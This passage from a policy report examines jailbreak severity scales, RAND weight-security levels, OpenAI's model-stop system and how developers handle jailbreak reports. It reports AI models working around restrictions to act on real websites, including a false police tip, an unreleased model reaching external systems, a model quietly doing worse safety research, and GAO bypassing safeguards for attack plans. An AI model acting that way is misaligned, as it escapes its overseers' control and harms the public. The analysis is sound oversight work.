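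Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a common CVSS-style scale based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes, so the bigger change may be in who supports the scale. In its series on safety frameworks, the Forum listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already helping Anthropic with its draft, so the Forum's involvement could add Meta and OpenAI. The list does not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's July tests, or any Chinese developer.

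Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, under a March 2025 agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A common scale would help a company receiving a rival's warning judge how urgent it is. No government is known to base its decisions on the Forum's scale or on Anthropic's.

### What CVSS got wrong

Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, long enough to show how a severity scale fails in practice.

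One weakness of CVSS is that people score the same flaw differently. Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 9.8 (Critical) if anyone can exploit it over the internet, without a password or a victim's help, and gain full control of a system. If the scorer judges the attack complex to carry out and changes nothing else, the score falls to 8.1 (High).

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS and found that they rated several parts of the score inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. CVSS is a mature system with detailed written guidance. Scorers of jailbreaks would have less guidance and would also have to judge what every other available model can do, so they would probably disagree more. If two of them differed by one point in the same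 direction on every axis, their totals would be four points apart.

Before anyone relies on the scale, Anthropic and its partners could measure how consistently different teams apply it. They could give the same 30 or 40 past jailbreaks to several independent teams, hide the developers' names as far as possible, and publish how often the teams chose the same level. Low agreement would show which axes need clearer rules.

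The other weakness is that severity scores do not measure how likely an attack is. A team with time to fix only one of two flaws should usually choose one that scores 7.5 and has a 40% chance of being attacked this month over one that scores 9.8 and has a 0.1% chance. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix is no better than choosing at random.

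Security specialists added two other systems to make up for this. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 data points, including records of real attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy.

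Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a numerical score. Users answer questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and how important the affected system is, and the answers determine how urgently to act. CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, has replaced CVSS with SSVC in its rules on how quickly federal agencies must repair flaws.

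Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), and building one would be difficult. EPSS relies on public identifiers for software flaws and on sensors around the world that record attempts to exploit them. Evidence that people are using a jailbreak is mostly in the developer's logs. To estimate how likely an attack is, a government would have to ask the developer for this evidence or require the developer to report it.

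The CJS scale partly makes up for this by including likelihood in the score, since ease of weaponization and discoverability both affect how soon attacks might begin. But combining likelihood and potential harm in one number means that a catastrophic but secret jailbreak could get the same level as a moderate one that is spreading online, though the first needs a careful repair and the second a fast one. Scorers could avoid this confusion by publishing the four separate scores next to the level, as CVSS users do with the components of their scores.

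Even a perfect estimate of severity and likelihood would not describe the real risk to a particular organisation. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė, 2025) argues that a model's capabilities alone cannot show what risk it poses, and that assessors should also consider operational factors and the impact of an attack. Researchers had previously worried about abilities that never became practical threats. Resilient Cyber argues that risk also depends on where a model runs. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. A developer can't know everywhere its customers use a model, so customers would have to do some of the assessment themselves, which few organisations did with CVSS.

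### Objections to the scale

Critics can fairly object that the companies drafting the scale are the ones whose models it would judge. Anthropic's June comparison gives its own incident the lowest possible level, and a developer that scores its own jailbreaks will always be tempted to find that rivals' models can do the same. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI has good contacts at many developers, but even without a scale they already contest the severity of what it reports.

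But developers know more than anyone else about how jailbreaks work, and a published scale at least lets outsiders check a company's reasoning. The conflict of interest is therefore more serious when developers score jailbreaks than when they draft the scale, and an independent scorer would remove much of it.

An independent body could also take over the scale. Resilient Cyber favours OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The project has reached version 0.8, and its founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The newsletter's author is also a founding member, so the recommendation is not neutral.

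The moving baseline is a harder problem here than in tests of capability gain. A company's score can fall because rival models improve or because rivals' safeguards are weak. FAR.AI, for example, found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If scorers count what a jailbroken Grok 4.5 can do as "widely available", then a Fable 5 jailbreak that yields the same help scores zero. If they count only what Grok does with its safeguards working, the same jailbreak may score several points. Anthropic's draft refers to "publicly deployed resources", which could fit either reading.

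The reply, as with capability tests, is that blocking what attackers can easily get elsewhere achieves little, and openly available models already provide a good deal of it. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to various models. The leading open-weight model gave answers that broke the testers' rules 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time. Attackers clearly have alternatives, though these results do not show that the open model's answers were as useful as a frontier model's would have been.

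This reply is weaker over several years, because small gains can add up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from harmonized industry practices. Scorers could give each jailbreak two scores for capability gain, one against today's tools and one against the tools available on a fixed earlier date. A developer could use the first to decide what to repair next, and a government could use the second to track the total increase.

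The scale also covers only cyber jailbreaks. A prompt that unlocked both hacking and biological weapons would be rated for the hacking alone. Cyber is a reasonable place to start because every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk (Frontier Model Forum, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026). Discoverability and ease of weaponization could be scored for biology with few changes, but capability gain could not. A scorer can check within hours whether another model finds the same software flaw, whereas a laboratory trial with 153 novices could not settle how much AI helped them. Biology may need a scale that starts from how dangerous the information is and assumes some gain unless there is good evidence against it.

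A last objection is that Anthropic and its partners wrote the scale after the June order and partly because of it, so either side could use it to reargue the dispute over Fable 5. Officials could cite the freedom to raise a level and claim that the Amazon report had been serious all along, and Anthropic could cite the stopping rule and claim that the report had never mattered. The best protection is to settle the rules and test them first on cases outside the dispute, such as UK AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. CNAS reports that the institute found it in April 2026 after six hours of work. It would score high on breadth, but its discoverability score would depend on whether six hours of work by one of the world's best teams counts as easy.

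## Measuring how well a developer protects its models

Jailbreak tests and severity scores are designed for attackers who have to go through the developer's servers, but someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere. A model can also do damage from inside the company during training or testing, when its safeguards may be off. A uniform test would therefore have to cover the developer's security as well as the product's.

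### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of how well developers protect their models use a scale from the American research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five grades by resources and skill and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then asked experts how feasible each method was for attackers of each grade, and defined one security level (SL) per grade.

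| Level | Attackers the system should stop | A measure RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
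| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A limit, built into hardware, on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for the three weaker grades of attacker but feasible for states. A company that planned only for criminals might never have considered them.

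RAND lists sample measures for each level, but a system reaches the level only if it would probably stop the attacker. Two companies could install identical defences but reach different levels because one has a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. Another company might stop the same attackers with measures not on the list. RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

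Because the levels are defined by attackers, an inspector can't directly observe which level a system meets. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers for its level but gives no percentage, and it promises even less for SL5. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

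### What level developers have reached

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and much of the later work has been about getting there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short, and describes a group that wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out five matching levels for protecting know-how rather than weights, since a thief may be able to pick up know-how from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

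The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies are at roughly SL3, so they could disrupt criminals and insiders but not states. This may be generous, because the article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's access on the day of its limited launch. Using a model is different from copying it, but SL3 is supposed to cover misuse of insiders' access, and its benchmark requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer.

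In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, although this was becoming less common. A company that allows this does not meet even RAND's sample measures for SL2.

Developers tend to cite other standards in their own claims. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, along with encrypted weights and multi-person approval. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period. Both are useful evidence of good management, but neither shows which attackers the company could stop.

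### Counting people, hours and break-ins

Some parts of a developer's security can be counted, such as how many people have access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

Suppose that each person with access independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being bribed, threatened or impersonated by a thief. The chance that this happens to at least one person in a year is about 3% with 30 people and 63% with 1,000. If copying the weights takes two people's approval, the chance that a thief gets both approvals is about 0.04% with 30 people and 26% with 1,000. A regulator would therefore need to know how many people have access and what one person can do alone. It should also count people who can copy the weights separately from those who can only run the model.

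Time to detect an intrusion is hard to measure because a company can average only the intrusions it has found. A company that caught three unskilled intruders in an hour each but missed a spy who stayed for two years could report an average of one hour. RAND notes that most campaigns by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Tests with hired attackers give a more accurate figure because the attackers know exactly when they got in.

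How quickly defenders need to notice a thief depends on how fast the thief can copy the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying them takes about 23 days, so a company that usually notices intruders within a week has time to react. If the thief can use 100 such connections at once, copying takes less than six hours, so the limit would have to apply to all connections combined. RAND's experts also disagreed about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would do little except hinder legitimate work.

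The results of a penetration test, in which a company hires people to try to break into its systems, depend on who does the hacking and what help they get. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and a chance to test what an insider could do. At SL4, testers also try to steal the model's weights, by hand and with automated tools, which is about as close as anyone can come to measuring protection against theft directly. As with jailbreak tests, a company that reports that testers failed to break in should also report their budget, time and starting access.

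These results also go out of date. Nevo expects AI models to make poorly funded attackers more dangerous. A company could fall from SL3 to SL2 without changing its defenses if the criminals it used to stop bought access to a better model. A test run last year without current models would not reveal this.

### How quickly a developer can stop a model

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks models running on the company's research infrastructure and halts their output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". This is an unusually precise figure for a developer to publish about an internal control.

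*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), explains how Control Room works. When monitoring finds a problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

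The accounts agree on the figure of 35 seconds but differ slightly on what it measures. OpenAI counts from the decision to intervene, whereas 凤凰网 counts from the moment Control Room receives the instruction. If a person takes two minutes to send the instruction, only the second method would give 35 seconds. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, describes the 35 seconds as an objective. A standard would have to specify the starting point and whether the figure is a target, an average or a maximum.

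Neither clock includes the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave targets for those steps in August. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. If both steps took the full time, the 35-second stop would make up about 1% of the total delay of just over an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy range took a little over five hours, so a model could make considerable progress in an hour. OpenAI may have become faster since August, and 凤凰网 reports that monitoring can now pause some jobs directly.

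A stop system has to be reliable as well as fast. Olivier mentions an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected halt. An outside tester could measure both speed and reliability by ordering stops without warning and recording the slowest time and every failure. If 300 independent drills produced no failures, the tester could be 95% confident that the system fails less than 1% of the time.

The 35-second figure applies only to research work. OpenAI has separate ways of withdrawing a model from the public and has not given a comparable time for them. Anthropic needed more than four hours to take Fable 5 offline in June, though it presumably spent some of that time working out how to comply with the order. Halting a model's output may not stop a program the model has already started on another machine, and no developer can halt a stolen copy.

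### Keeping tests from reaching the outside world

OpenAI tightened its controls because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according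 to press reports that month.

These incidents involved no theft or jailbreaking, so a developer could have had them even if it did well on every measure of theft and misuse. They also happened before or apart from any public release, so a test applied only to finished products would come too late. That is a good reason to include test environments in the criteria.

OpenAI has adopted a design rule that taking over one job or one supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. An outside tester could check this by being given control of a single job and trying to get out. OpenAI has since added an automatic safeguard to its offline training, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The work stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

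These precautions take time and money. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watched. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks, and many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. A competitor that skipped these precautions would save both, which is an argument for applying the same rule to everyone. But a complete ban on internet access would make some tests less realistic, so a rule could allow exceptions if the tester limited which sites the model could reach and had someone watching.

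OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other high-risk industries use, but acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

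### Why this part is hard to standardise

A developer can't publish everything a regulator would want to know, because describing its defences would help attackers. RAND's SL4 measures include keeping sensitive details of the weight security system confidential. Outsiders therefore have to rely on someone who has seen the details in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment, and Reuters reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists government penetration tests as one way to check a developer's security.

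A developer can pass a security audit and still be open to attack, because auditors check whether agreed controls exist and work within an agreed scope, while attackers look for weaknesses outside it. RAND gives the example of LastPass, which stores people's passwords. The attack on the company began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. An auditor who examined only the company's own machines would have missed the flaw.

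Security against state attackers is especially hard to measure because they adapt to what they find and can prepare for years. Estimating the cost of an attack, as FAR.AI did for jailbreaks, works badly for these attackers. RAND warns that a browser flaw might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one from an earlier operation can reuse it for far less. Testers also can't measure a success rate by running thousands of trials, as they do with jailbreaks, because the most capable states carry out only a handful of top-priority operations and most of the evidence national security experts have about such attacks is secret.

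Regulators could probably set common tests up to SL3, where RAND's experts disagreed mainly about details. For SL4 and SL5, officials with access to secret intelligence would still have to judge each company's defences individually.

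## How companies differ in thresholds, reporting and repair

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets detailed help with a chemical weapon from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. What happens next depends on the company, because each one decides for itself when a model needs strong safeguards, whether outsiders can report a jailbreak, and how soon to fix it.

### When a model needs stronger protection

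Companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they manage the most serious risks. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises safeguards of a given strength. So a jailbreak shows that a company has fallen short of its framework only if the company had already decided that its model was over the threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for chemical weapons in their spring 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's "High" threshold covered a model that gives people with a basic relevant background meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold covered a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them.

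A model that could guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent, but couldn't help spread it, would therefore have met OpenAI's definition and perhaps not Anthropic's. A model that helped someone build a radiological device could have met only Anthropic's. Neither company put a number on "meaningful" or "significantly", so it is unclear whether a 1.4-fold rise in success, the estimate from the trial with 153 novices, would be enough.

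OpenAI and Anthropic differed more on cyberattacks. OpenAI had two formal thresholds, High and Critical, while Anthropic had none at the time and listed cyber operations as an ability that needed more investigation.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 companies' frameworks in much more detail. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

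A company that copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 51% (the "peer ceiling"). This means much of the gap between companies comes from measures that at least one competitor has already found workable.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
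| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (including thresholds) | 17% | 28% |

Even the best company practices are weakest in the area that includes thresholds. A regulator could borrow decent governance rules from the best companies, but not a good threshold, because no company has written one. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure.

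Most frameworks also leave major decisions to the company's discretion. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualifying major steps such as pausing development, often with no clear statement of who makes the final decision. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. The researchers accept that some flexibility may be sensible while the science is uncertain, but conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

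The scores are based on what companies promise in their documents, and a company could do far more or less than it promises. The researchers also gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of how good it was. Anthropic's 34% therefore means that outsiders have somewhat more to check its behaviour against, but it isn't evidence that Claude is harder to jailbreak than ChatGPT.

### Where the researcher can report it

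Adam Gleave of FAR.AI wrote his August 2026 article on jailbreak disclosure with Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research programme. Both have reported jailbreaks themselves, and FAR.AI tests models for many developers, so they know the system well but also have an interest in companies taking such reports more seriously. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, the researcher with the chemical weapons jailbreak would have had these options that summer:

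| Company | Where to send the report | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A bounty programme, which pays for flaws | The company must first accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | A bounty programme | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | No set procedure |

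The last row is based on Barton-Cooper's experience of reporting a universal jailbreak to the company, then called xAI, in October 2025. Barton-Cooper's email included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply.

Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that these programmes are unsuitable because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Jailbreaks can rarely be patched as neatly as software flaws often can, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports them, since Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in under three weeks, though this produced more false positives. Even if Google is right about repairs, it would still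 need to know about a jailbreak before it could start fixing it.

A company may also have legal reasons not to answer. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence in court. Nobody has shown that this is why any particular company did not answer, and a company with a small or disorganised safety team would also leave questions unanswered.

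The same company may also handle jailbreak reports differently depending on the type of risk. After the June shutdown, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The channel is unpaid, but anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may warn other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. A researcher with a chemical weapons jailbreak, which could be far more dangerous, still had to go through the closed programme. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had intervened over cyber risks but not chemical ones.

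### Who grades it and who sets the deadline

After receiving a report, the developer decides how serious the flaw is, often using a scoring guide that the researcher cannot see. These guides differ so much that, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, a flaw that one company rates as most severe might barely interest another. The developer also decides when to update its safeguards, and does not guarantee that it will.

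In ordinary software security, a researcher who disagrees with the company has some leverage. Researchers usually give the company a few months to repair a flaw before publishing it, so the company faces a known deadline. If the company does not respond, the researcher can go to the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that has brokered repairs between researchers and software makers since 1988.

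The bounty programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks remove most of that leverage. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Participants have no clear way to appeal if the company rejects or downgrades a report. Researchers outside the programmes can post a jailbreak publicly, which may force a quick repair but also makes a working method available to anyone who wants a chemical weapon.

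Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept that there is good reason to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but the agreements restrict more than that. In the imagined case, a researcher who reported the jailbreak to Anthropic's bounty programme might not be allowed to tell Google, OpenAI or SpaceXAI that their products had the same flaw, because the terms do not clearly permit it. Anthropic could warn Google and OpenAI through the Frontier Model Forum, but SpaceXAI was not a listed member.

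In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's process. This gives dissatisfied researchers another way to report a flaw, but it works only if developers choose to respond.

### The government's covert tests

A government tester has more standing than a lone researcher, and in spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test close to the imagined case. It secretly tested the four most used platforms, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios chosen with experts: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned each platform to one scenario and replaced the platforms' names with the letters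 A to D.

At some point, each of the four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. GAO still got past the safeguards on all four with common techniques and obtained an attack plan from each in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved a vehicle bomb, and two involved attacks on the grid, one by drone and one with firearms. All four plans included specific targets.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. They judged that all four contained enough to plan and carry out an attack. The plans had flaws. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions roads in the wrong place in one case and high walls that would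 have hidden the targets in another.

GAO tested each platform only once and gave two of them a different task from the other two, so readers cannot use the results to rank the companies, even if they know which company each letter stands for. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models and said it could not verify the findings, but it accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request.

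Four successes in four attempts still provide some evidence about the success rate. If each attempt had a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed only about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Assuming the four platforms were about equally resistant, a skilled person with half a day to work probably had at least an even chance of getting a plan.

A developer and an outside tester can judge the same test very differently. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the developers. The company's representatives said that about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third a redirection towards something less harmful. That leaves almost no harmful answers, yet GAO still obtained a terror plan. Perhaps the company missed some harmful answers, or perhaps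 answers that looked harmless separately were dangerous together. A developer that scores each prompt separately could report an attack success rate near zero even though the attacker got everything he wanted.

### What happened afterwards

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. This is a fair point, since GAO finished testing in the spring but published the results on 18 November, and Fable 5 did not exist during the tests. But nobody appears to have repeated the tests on the newer models, so the public has only the companies' own statements as evidence of improvement.

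Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study and was due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, promised a hearing on AI risks in January 2027. No federal agency is known to have restricted any of the four platforms because of GAO's findings. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department had acted against Fable 5 the day after officials heard of Amazon's findings.

| | Amazon's findings on Fable 5 | GAO's covert tests |
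|---|---|---|
| Harm | Finding software flaws and, once, exploiting one | Bombings and attacks on the electrical grid |
| Method | One narrow technique | Common techniques, on all four platforms |
| What the model added | Nothing that weaker models could not do, according to Anthropic | Speed |
| Known consequence | Both Anthropic models offline within hours of the order | Promised improvements and a planned hearing |

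On the face of it, the government reacted more strongly to the smaller danger. There are several reasons to be careful about that conclusion.

GAO works for Congress and cannot order a company to do anything, so its slow publication schedule is little evidence of what the Commerce Department would have done with the same findings in April. The models also gave a different kind of help in each case. GAO says on its website that the information in the plans was not new, and that the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. Saving several weeks is a real gain for a terrorist, although GAO did not have a comparison group try the same task without AI. A bomber still has to buy materials and travel to the target, and the police may notice, whereas an attacker with a good software exploit can use it against thousands of organisations from another country.

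Whatever Amazon had obtained, officials also had reason to worry about the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to restrict. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that a Mythos model found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours during an authorised exercise. At a hearing on 11 June, the day before the export order, Senator Mark Warner said of the exercise that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official who spoke to the Associated Press was more cautious, saying that finding flaws within hours did not necessarily mean the model could exploit them in that time. Even on the cautious account, an official who knew of the exercise could reasonably treat a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards as more urgent than one in an older chatbot's.

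So the difference in treatment does not prove that the government was unfair to Anthropic. The difference in what the companies had to show afterwards is harder to defend. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic reported that it could block Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. No authority is known to have asked the four companies in GAO's tests for a comparable figure, although two of the plans were for mass-casualty bombings.

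### How attackers and companies respond

An attacker needs only one model that will help, so for many harms the public is about as safe as the least secure capable model. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each. If Grok 4.5 can explain the same chemistry as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, doubling the cost of attacking those two does nothing to stop someone who tries Grok.

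Attackers seem to try different kinds of models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) describes a closed briefing in April at which government-backed terrorism researchers told members that extremists were increasingly turning to "uncensored" models, which have had their safeguards removed. Others try to jailbreak mainstream products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack planning.

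A common minimum standard for the large companies would therefore help most where an attacker needs a good commercial model but not the best one. It would do less to restrict information that a modified open-weight model can already supply. For the most advanced cyberattacks, which only one or two models can carry out, the safeguards on those models matter much more than the average safeguards across the industry.

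Companies can also learn from how officials treat their competitors. Anthropic had the highest score in SaferAI's study, but David Sacks used the company's own warnings about Mythos-class models to defend the order against it. Amazon's prompt report led to a shutdown at a company it had invested in. Another developer might describe its next model more modestly, test it less openly, or settle such matters privately. Vague promises also carry less legal risk, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks.

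So far there is little evidence that the Fable 5 case has made companies more secretive. Stelling and colleagues found weakened commitments before the case, so those must have other causes. Anthropic was also unusual in having both the most worrying cyber model and an ongoing dispute with the administration, so it is hard to tell how much its candour contributed to the order. Anthropic still published an account in October of Claude's unintended actions on real websites, and OpenAI reported in November that one of its models had done worse work on safety research without disclosing it.

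Anthropic made the one clear change in reporting practice after June when it opened its cyber jailbreak reporting channel to everyone. This suggests that government pressure can make a company more open, but the channel covers only the kind of jailbreak that got Anthropic into trouble. Anthropic kept its non-disclosure agreement for chemical and biological weapons.

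## What current rules require and what they leave to negotiation

Companies can choose their own thresholds and repair deadlines because almost no law sets them. Among the United States, the European Union, Britain and China, only China has published numerical thresholds that an AI service must meet, and most of those concern the political and social content of its answers. The other governments ask developers to share models for testing, or require them to test by any method they can justify.

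| Regime | Who must test | What the tests cover | Published pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI agreements | Nobody, but five developers have agreed to share models | National security risks | None | The developer, after hearing CAISI's findings |
| US: order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody, but developers may submit models | Cyber capability | None (a classified threshold decides which models count) | The NSA director, on which models count |
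| US: White House Accord | Six companies, by promise | Their own controls and their models' conduct | None | Each company, its auditor and its board |
| California and New York | Large developers | Catastrophic risks, by the company's own method | None | The company, which the state can fine |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risks and security | None | The developer first, then the European Commission |
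| UK | Nobody | Capabilities and safeguards | None | The developer |
| China | Providers of public generative AI services | Training data, answers and refusals | Yes | The internet regulator |

### Testing agreements and the June order

CAISI's agreements are the oldest of the federal arrangements. Three more developers joined in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that CAISI would assess cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security risks, but that officials were not blocking releases. The reviews could still affect how and when a model comes out, because a company that ignored a serious warning would struggle to explain itself after an attack.

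President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark is to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

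The threshold determines which models the government would like to review, but the order doesn't specify what result would justify delaying one. The threshold is also based only on cyber capability, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful with biological weapons.

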